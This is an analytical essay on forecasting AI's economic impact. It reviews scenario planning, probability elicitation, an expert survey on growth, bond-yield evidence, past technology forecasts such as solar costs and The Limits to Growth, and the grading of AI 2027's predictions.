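The method of adding time for gaps has a poor track record. People tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones, as they did after computers mastered chess. Defenders answer that people usually knew earlier benchmarks were far from real work, and that modern research benchmarks are closer. That is probably true, but it is a reason to expect smaller gaps rather than none.

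Sarma and colleagues report both sides of a broader dispute about the value of a long, detailed story. Supporters think a chain of dated events forces critics to name the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a chain of plausible steps can still add up to an implausible whole. The detail is useful for criticism, and it helped critics find real errors in the timelines model. But it weakens the story as a forecast, because the complete sequence of events is less likely than any one of its parts.

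### Weaknesses of the method

Such outside checks are rare. In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues found that single teams or individuals had built most of the influential models of AI progress, and that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the results. They recommend having separate teams look for the conditions under which a forecast fails. The review concentrates on quantitative forecasts and spends only a few paragraphs on building scenarios. Its main advice to planners is to choose scenarios as military planners do, picking ones that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, without first agreeing on their probabilities.

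A small set of scenarios can easily omit an important one. Sarma and colleagues urge readers to prepare for a range of futures, and they think another "AI winter", a long slump in research and investment, is plausible. Yet they largely assume that present trends in AI will continue and do not develop a scenario in which progress stagnates.

The result also depends on who takes part and what the organisers tell them. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had. AI forecasters and developers often belong to the same social circles, so a group of them may share the same mistakes. The Delphi method reduces the influence of senior or forceful people by collecting opinions anonymously over several rounds, but it can't add the views of people who weren't invited. Researchers ran at least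 13 Delphi studies on AI between 2014 and 2024.

Vivid stories tend to seem more likely than they are, and like other forecasts, they can change what happens. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target that chipmakers planned around. A widely read story about a race between America and China could likewise persuade officials on both sides that they have to race. It could also prompt them to prepare for the dangers it describes, which might keep the predicted events from happening.

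The hardest weakness to fix is that many scenarios can't be wrong. The ministry's four worlds cover every combination of fast and slow, so whatever happens will resemble one of them. Sarma and colleagues credit science fiction with anticipating cyberspace and social media, but this means little unless someone also counts the inventions it predicted that never appeared.

AI 2027 does better than most scenarios because it gives dates and amounts, such as revenue of $35 billion for the leading AI company in 2026. But the easiest figures to check come from the part that extends trends. Even if they all proved accurate, they would provide little evidence about what a superhuman AI would want or how a government would respond to it. The scenario also gives no probability for either ending, so if one of them came true, we still couldn't say how good the forecast had been. Kokotajlo's group has since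 produced a successor, *AI 2040* (mentioned in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland).

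## Putting probabilities on transformative scenarios

Many scenario writers leave out probabilities because they think nobody can estimate them. Others reply that people who have to act on a scenario need to know how likely it is.

### Should scenarios carry numbers?

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction behind this dispute in 1921. He used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from many similar cases, as a fire insurer does, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual for that. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave the obsolescence of a new invention as an example of uncertainty, writing of such matters that "we simply do not know". Explosive growth from AI fits Knight's description of uncertainty well, because it could begin only once and no earlier economy had machines that could do most research.

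Scenario planners also object to assigning probabilities because managers who hear that one scenario has a 60 percent chance may plan for that one and ignore the rest. Shell's planners generally left probabilities out for this reason.

The opposing view goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who argued in the 1920s that a person's probabilities can be inferred from the bets they would accept. Someone who would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if growth passes 30 percent by 2050 gives that event about a 10 percent chance, and they can set that price without any record of similar cases.

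Decisions commit people to probabilities in the same way. Suppose an emergency unemployment scheme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of losses if AI caused mass unemployment, but would otherwise achieve nothing. The scheme is worth its cost if the chance of mass unemployment is above 5 percent (1 ÷ 20). A ministry that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower. The ministry may not need a precise estimate. If its advisers' estimates run from 10 to 30 percent, the scheme is worth its cost at any of them. If they run from 1 to 10 percent, the decision depends on a probability that no data can settle, and Knight's objection is strongest in that case.

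Using words instead of numbers for probabilities mostly hides disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Numbers also let others score a forecaster. The usual measure, the Brier score, is

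score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to something that happens scores 0.09, and one who gives it 30 percent scores 0.49. Over hundreds of questions, the averages separate good forecasters from bad ones. A single rare event reveals much less. If one person gives explosive growth by 2040 a 2 percent chance, another gives it 14 percent, and it does not happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.0196, which are both excellent. Scoring can therefore identify people whose judgment is usually sound, but it may never show which of these two was right.

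### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to put numbers on AI scenarios. It reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little.

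Respondents first gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI does half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI does almost all five-day software jobs, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
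- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The scenarios did not specify adoption, so respondents had to judge how much regulation or habit would delay it.

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, giving slow progress 45.0 percent and rapid progress 12.6 percent, while the public gave rapid progress 18.1 percent. Respondents then forecast the American economy, first overall and then assuming each scenario had occurred. The table shows the median answers.

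| | Economists | AI experts | Super-forecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 10th to 90th percentile for that | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
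| Adults in the labour force in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth in 2050, if progress is rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth is higher than most official baselines but still close to past growth. The changes they forecast under rapid progress are large by ordinary standards. About 62.6 percent of adults were in the labour force in early 2025. In the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the jobs lost by 2050 to AI. The richest tenth last held 80 percent of American wealth in 1939. But no group's median growth forecast is close to 30 percent.

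The economists do not get their modest overall forecast by dismissing rapid progress. Weighting their median growth forecasts for each scenario by its probability gives

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = 2.5 percent

If they became certain of rapid progress, their forecast for the late 2020s would rise only to 3.3 percent.

The economists gave several reasons in their written explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, summarises them for general readers in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, starting with slow and uneven adoption. Economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains, and shortages of power, chips and data centres to limit how much AI anyone could run.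 Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. A few thought that rapid progress might reduce GDP by causing war, unrest, human extinction or large numbers of people to stop working.

The people who forecast the highest growth emphasised scientific breakthroughs. Some of them questioned the measure, because American statistics might not include an economy that expands into space, and the United States might no longer exist.

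Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect little by 2050. By then, AI that surpassed people at most tasks in 2030 would have had twenty years to spread. The economists expect people to use generative AI in 62 percent of working hours by 2050 if progress is rapid. They must therefore think that something other than delay will hold growth to 3.5 percent. Tasks that only people can do could limit growth, but the rapid scenario leaves few of them, since robots can do most physical work too. Political limits on AI, or an energy shortage that lasts for decades, would fit the forecast better.

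Agreement on the probabilities of scenarios and the effects of policies would not settle which policies to adopt. Economists in the survey expected a retraining programme to bring one more adult in a hundred into the labour force by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 72 percent supported it. They thought a federal job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy in the survey, but only 14 percent of them supported it, compared with 57 percent of the public.

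### Where the forecasters disagree

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who forecast different growth rates disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by combining the economists' forecasts into one distribution and splitting its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. These are the shares for growth in 2030:

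| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Differences between economists about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between forecasters, nearly all of it about what AI will do to the economy once it reaches a given level of capability. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong about these forecasters.

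That conclusion is right for the people surveyed, but largely because they expect AI progress to have little effect on growth. The variance figures imply that rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to the economists' average growth forecast. An economist who gives it a 20 percent chance therefore expects growth only 0.13 points higher than one who gives it 7 percent. If rapid progress added ten points, the same differences in probability would produce a hundred times as much variance. The result doesn't explain why someone who expects 30 percent growth disagrees with someone who expects 3 percent.

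Karger and colleagues discuss several weaknesses in their calculation. Each scenario bundles research, software, creative work and robotics, so two respondents who both assumed rapid progress may have imagined different AI capabilities. The calculation would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. The researchers think this effect was small, since most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios. The economists' growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so separating them would probably shift no more than one or two percent of the variance.

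A more serious worry is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The survey page prominently displayed charts of past data, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on them too much. Respondents who saw forty years of growth mostly between 0 and 5 percent might hesitate to enter 15 percent. Showing the charts to only a random half of respondents would measure the effect.

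Some evidence suggests that growth forecasts do not change when beliefs about AI do. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that answers monthly surveys, took a shorter version of the questionnaire. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5 percent. This is weak evidence because the two samples differ. Economists may be extending the old trend and adding AI as an afterthought, or they may have considered AI's effect and concluded that its capabilities matter little for growth.

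### What a median hides

A median is the middle of a distribution, so it barely responds to what happens at the ends. Suppose that a forecaster expects growth of 2.5 percent, give or take 1.5 points, but also sees a 2 percent chance that growth will be 30 percent. The median moves only from 2.5 to about 2.54 percent. The mean becomes

(0.98 × 2.5) + (0.02 × 30) = 3.05 percent

which is more than half a point higher. If both growth rates lasted for ten years, average output at the end would be 20 percent above output on the 2.5 percent path. After twenty years it would be more than three times as high, almost entirely because of the unlikely case.

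Asking for a range hardly helps when an extreme outcome is this unlikely. In the same example, the 90th percentile rises only from 4.4 to 4.6 percent. Karger and colleagues asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so a respondent who gave explosive growth a 2 percent chance could have entered almost the same three numbers as one who ruled it out. They then fitted a normal distribution to each person's growth forecasts, which for such numbers puts practically no probability on growth of 30 percent. When they pooled the distributions, they also capped growth at 10 percent to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. The cap was reasonable for their purpose, but it means we can't use the pooled results to estimate the probability of explosive growth.

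The median across respondents also hides minority views. If 45 of 100 economists expected growth of 30 percent and the rest expected about 2.5 percent, the median would still be about 2.5 percent. In the survey, a quarter of the AI experts saw at least a one in ten chance of 15.9 percent growth or more in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. A quarter of the economists saw at least the same chance of 10 percent growth or more. Separately, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2024 that explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

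Whether the median or the mean is more useful depends on the decision. A finance ministry estimating next year's tax receipts can reasonably plan around the median. The mean is a poor guide for most people, because a small chance of enormous wealth can dominate it even though the hundredth doubling of income is worth far less to anyone than the first. A government preparing for mass unemployment needs the probability of extreme outcomes and some idea of what life would be like under them, which neither the median nor the mean provides. Surveys could measure that probability directly, for example by asking for the chance that growth will exceed 10 percent, and then 30 percent.

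### How stories inflate probabilities

Scenarios can cause the opposite error. At a forecasting congress in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts about events in the following year. Half of them estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average estimate was 0.14 percent. The other half gave an average of 0.47 percent to the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations.

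Those estimates can't both be right, because every future with an invasion and a break is also a future with a break. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and as the last factor is at most one, adding an event can never make a story more likely. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the longer story easier to imagine. In the same way, people might think "AI wipes out call-centre jobs, a new party wins the election, and Congress taxes robots by 2032" more likely than "Congress taxes robots by 2032".

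Some psychologists object that the fallacy depends on wording. Gerd Gigerenzer and others found that far fewer people commit it when they are asked how many cases out of a hundred would fit each description. The diplomatic estimates are harder to attribute to wording, because the analysts were professional forecasters and each saw only one version, so they had no reason to read it as a contrast with the other.

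Philip Tetlock, later one of Karger's co-authors, tested scenario exercises. He asked experts on Canada and Japan to judge the chances of several possible futures for those countries, such as Quebec seceding from Canada or staying. When the experts worked through detailed scenarios for each future, their probabilities rose, and they added up to more than 100% across sets of outcomes where exactly one had to happen. Each scenario had drawn attention to reasons why that future might occur, and the experts did not lower their probabilities for the others to compensate. Open-minded experts, who were better forecasters in Tetlock's other tests, inflated their probabilities more than experts committed to one big theory, because they were more willing to take each story seriously.

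Suppose a planning team considers four futures one at a time and gives them probabilities of 40, 35, 30 and 25 percent, which add up to 130 percent. Dividing each by 1.3 brings the total to 100 percent, but if the team overestimated the vivid and unlikely futures most, the probabilities of those futures will still be too high.

Karger and colleagues checked that each person's three probabilities added up to one, but answers that pass this check can still be biased. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to start by giving each listed option an equal share and then adjust too little. With three scenarios, the equal share is 33 percent. If Karger and colleagues had split rapid progress into two scenarios, respondents would probably have given the pair more than the 14 percent they gave the single one. This bias makes the tail look larger, while the fitted curves make it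 look smaller, and we don't know which effect is stronger.

### Reading probabilities from interest rates

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. In a simple model,

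real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth of consumption

where γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A fuller version subtracts a term for uncertainty, because people save more when they are unsure of their future income. Take impatience of 1 percent and γ equal to one. If people expect consumption to grow by 2 percent a year and see no danger of extinction, the rate is 3 percent. Expected growth of 30 percent would raise it to 31 percent. A 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, with ordinary growth, would raise it to 8 percent.

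Good and bad outcomes therefore both raise the real interest rate, so we can't infer from a high rate which one investors expect, but a low rate is evidence against both. In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The argument depends on a link between growth and interest rates, but older studies found a weak or even negative one. Chow and colleagues compared countries using longer-term rates and found that rates were higher where people expected faster growth and where growth later was faster.

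In the first version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. One would expect yields to rise if better AI meant faster growth or a greater danger of extinction. The July 2026 version extends the test to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields still fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier. It persisted when the researchers left out any one, two or three releases, and was often larger than one would expect by chance.

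With γ equal to two, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that an extra dollar is worth nothing.

These effects look too large when added up. If they were permanent, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the growth investors expected. On the other reading, the releases would have cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points, so that estimate must have started at 2.9 percent or higher. That amounts to a chance of nearly 60 percent over thirty years, and it is hard to believe that bond investors thought an extreme outcome was so likely before ChatGPT appeared.

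Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, noticed the same problem and added open models, whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. Among 47 releases, yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed models and rose by roughly 0.1 around open ones, so the effects cancel out when he pools them. Open and closed models use similar technology, and both kinds of release moved the Metaculus forecasts in similar ways, so it is difficult to see why only closed releases would make investors expect slower growth. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the expected date of general AI earlier and those that moved it later. He suggests that investors may care about who profits from AI or how it spreads, but allows that release dates may have coincided with other market movements.

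Falling yields may also be compatible with faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi list three possible explanations from other economists. AI may enrich shareholders but leave bondholders worse off, so that bondholders save more. It may direct income to wealthy households, who save a large part of it. Or it may make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents this last idea, which comes from work by Howard Kung and James Paron. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Other market evidence points towards optimism. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter use a 2026 model to infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from technology companies' spending on AI.

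The basic formula has critics too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brought treatments that people could buy only in twenty years, for example, they might save for them, which would lower interest rates today. The link from extinction to interest rates is also uncertain, because people who fear extinction may still save for the futures in which they survive. An investor who expects extinction gains from betting on higher rates only if other investors come to agree before it happens.

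Even if the theory is right, interest rates reveal only fairly strong beliefs. Suppose that a bond pays out in thirty years, and that by then there is a probability q of an outcome in which the money is worthless to its owner. Investors will pay only (1 − q) times the usual price, which raises the yearly yield by

−ln(1 − q) ÷ 30

A 50 percent chance of such an outcome would add 2.3 percentage points, which would be easy to notice. A 20 percent chance would add about 0.7 points, and a 2 percent chance only 0.07. Between late 2021 and late 2023, thirty-year real yields in the United States rose by more than two points, mostly because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to reduce inflation.

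## How the two approaches have performed

Surveys and bond prices show what people expect from AI, but most of those expectations are for dates still years away. Forecasts about older technologies can already be checked against what happened, as can some short-range forecasts about AI. Solar power offers the clearest comparison, because people using very different methods published numerical forecasts for it years in advance.

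### Solar power

Governments plan climate policy partly with integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and the climate. These models usually choose the cheapest mix of energy sources over time, on the assumption that people and firms make the best decisions available to them. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared the models' projections with what happened. They looked at 2,905 projections, made by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of building solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020.

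| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2,905 projections | 2.6% | 77 |
| Upper limit of all of them | 6% | 54 |
| Long-run solar trend, extended | about 10% | 35 |
| What happened | 15% | 20 |

Extending the trend would also have been too cautious, but much less so. Way and colleagues report that a forecast from 2010 that extended the past relation between cost and production was far more accurate than any projection by these models or by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

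The IEA also underestimated how much solar power people would install. Its 2009 outlook forecast roughly 240 gigawatts of world capacity in 2030. The world passed that in 2016 and added about twice that amount in 2024 alone. The IEA could defend its capacity forecast as budget offices defend theirs, by saying that its main scenario only showed where existing policies led. That wouldn't explain the errors in its cost projections, which were too high even when they assumed the strongest climate policies.

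Many of the models already contained the right mechanism, Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cheaper panels lead to more installation, which makes panels cheaper still. Henderson accused economists of ignoring this kind of positive feedback. In the models, the feedback could make the whole energy system switch to solar implausibly fast, so modelers capped the speed of installation and set floors below which costs could not fall. Real costs have since fallen below many of those floors.

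In this case a trend forecast predicted a transformation that equilibrium models missed. I think the caps and floors were more to blame than the assumption of equilibrium, since they made every result more pessimistic about solar power and had little evidence behind them. The same models did better on coal, oil and gas. Way and colleagues themselves use a mean-reverting equation for those fuels, because their inflation-adjusted prices are close to what they were 140 years ago. They also point out that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant, so a forecaster who expects every new technology to follow solar's path will usually be wrong.

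Cheap solar power has not noticeably changed the growth of national output. The forecast was right about solar power, but a single technology is easier to forecast than an economy.

### How far wrong a trend can be

A trend forecast is more useful if its likely error is known in advance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived that error for the cost of a technology. In their model

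y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. For an improving technology, μ is negative. This is the unit-root equation applied to cost instead of output, so shocks never fade.

The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a shock,

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

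The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimate of μ, which adds more to the forecast error as the horizon lengthens. Ten years ahead, the typical error is 5.5 times K when μ is estimated from five past changes, and 3.7 times K when it is estimated from thirty.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time. From 66 technologies they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on six years of data. The errors grew with how far ahead they looked, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that are related from year to year, with one bad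 year tending to follow another. Adding this effect to the model made it fit well, though they chose the strength of the effect to match the errors.

One forecast of solar panel prices starts from 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt. Their price had been falling by about 10 percent a year, with a typical yearly shock of 15 percent. At that rate, the natural logarithm of the price should fall by 1.7 over 17 years, to about 15 cents per watt in 2030. Allowing for runs of similar shocks in successive years, the typical error in the logarithm is 1.03. For the price in 2030 to be no lower than in 2013, the error would have to be at least 1.65 times the typical one, which has about a 5 percent chance of happening. By 2024, panels in much of the world cost less than 15 cents per watt.

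The test was easier for trend extrapolation than real forecasting would be. Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Nuclear power, whose cost rose, was among the 13 technologies they left out. Most of the 53 they kept are chemicals, and many of those series end by 1972, just before the oil crises that might have broken their trends.

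The trend forecasts became more accurate as they used more past data, so rates of improvement seem to have been fairly steady. The result was similar with up to 35 years of data, although only five technologies had records that long. AI has not followed that pattern so far. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 would have predicted slower progress in 2026 than METR later found.

The cause of the trend also matters. If costs fall with time, as in Moore's law, a government can wait for cheap panels. If they fall with production, as in Wright's law, someone has to buy the expensive ones first. Past forecasts do little to show which law is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. Way and colleagues also tested Wright's law using actual production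 figures from after the forecast date. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess future production, which the IEA got wrong.

### A hundred innovations from 1967

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, which set out their surprise-free projection, also lists 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight reviewers judge the list, and they rated fewer than half of the items as good and timely. A later review published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, found the scoring method reasonable. Kahn and Wiener gave no percentages, but if "very likely" means at least 80 percent, they were badly overconfident.

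The panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist Kay (1998) thinks this happened because Kahn's institute extended the recent pace of change. Someone who did that in 1966 would have expected far more change than happened in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, and too little only in electronics. If he is right, the futurists' main mistake was to trust a trend, and CBO made the same mistake about productivity in 1976.

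Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, and experts on a technology did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason for caution when using a chart of AI capabilities to forecast wages or politics.

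Scores like these depend heavily on who grades the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who bases his forecasts on exponential trends, counted 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Luu, a programmer who graded the forecasts of several well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. They did not grade identical lists, but the gap is so large that most of it must come from how generously each read vague predictions.

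### The Limits to Growth

The best-known forecast of a break in a trend is *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published in 1972 for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, resources and pollution through feedback loops. In its standard run, growth continues until extracting scarce resources takes so much capital that too little is left to maintain industry. Industrial output per person peaks early in the twenty-first century, and population falls decades later. When the team assumed more resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

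One piece of arithmetic in the book explains both its force and its reputation. If a reserve would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, then

years left = ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r

The oil reserves known in 1972 would have lasted 31 years at constant use. If use grew by 3.9 percent a year, they would have lasted 20 years, and reserves five times as large would have lasted only 50.

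Critics took the 20 years as a prediction that oil would run out in 1992. People have since burned more than twice the reserves known in 1972, yet known reserves have more than tripled. Economists including Robert Solow and William Nordhaus objected that the model had no prices. When oil becomes scarce, its price rises, so people burn less, look for more and switch to other fuels. In 1973 Nordhaus used the model's predecessor to show that steady technical progress could turn collapse into continued growth.

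Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* reply that the book gave the longer figure beside the shorter one and never claimed to predict dates. They also cite two comparisons of its model with real data. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 closely followed the standard run. In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared data with four of the model's scenarios, and growth stops fairly soon in both of the two that fitted best. In one, which assumes doubled resources, pollution causes a collapse, while in the other, rapid technical progress makes the decline milder.

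That fit is weak support for a collapse, because the scenarios hardly differ before about 2020. Until then they all show growth, as a trend line would. The book's distinctive claim is about the decades now beginning. The economists have been right about minerals so far, since higher prices brought new supplies and substitutes. Their argument works less well for pollution, because most of the world's carbon dioxide emissions are still priced low or not at all.

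### AI forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21 to 44 percent, and the superforecasters 7 to 20 percent. The superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal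 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. One unexpectedly good generation of models can produce all of these misses, so they are not independent. But skill at ordinary forecasting evidently did not keep people from underestimating AI.

A later survey attracted people who expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 respondents, half of whom thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. The last column divides the actual change by the forecast change, so 100 percent means a perfect forecast.

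| | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
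| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The respondents forecast benchmark results well but were much worse at forecasting revenue and public opinion, as one would expect from Wise's study. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, even from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of results gave little reason to prefer either view.

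A single wrong input can ruin a longer forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. Scott Alexander's later review, quoted by a reader in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that she was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a nearly 4-fold gain and the actual rate a 243-fold gain. Her main evidence came from an image-recognition task that was already easy and had little room for large improvements. She had named algorithmic progress as the input she was least sure of.

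### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 has been graded twice by the people who wrote it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) measures actual progress on each quantity as a share of the progress the scenario predicted. The overall result was about 65 percent, so AI took roughly 15 months to make the progress that the scenario predicted for 10.

That figure averages over categories. Averaging over the 15 separate predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group prefers the lower figure because it regards computing power as less central than what AI can do. The individual results differ widely:

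- OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5 percent in mid-2025. The story had it rising from 72 to 85, so progress was at 19 percent of the predicted pace.
- Time horizons grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but at 66 percent of the pace in the faulty graph that it had first published.

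In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the pace in its scenario. Some of the increase may come from a change in scoring, since the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one it missed on SWE-bench. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AI able to replace a leading company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

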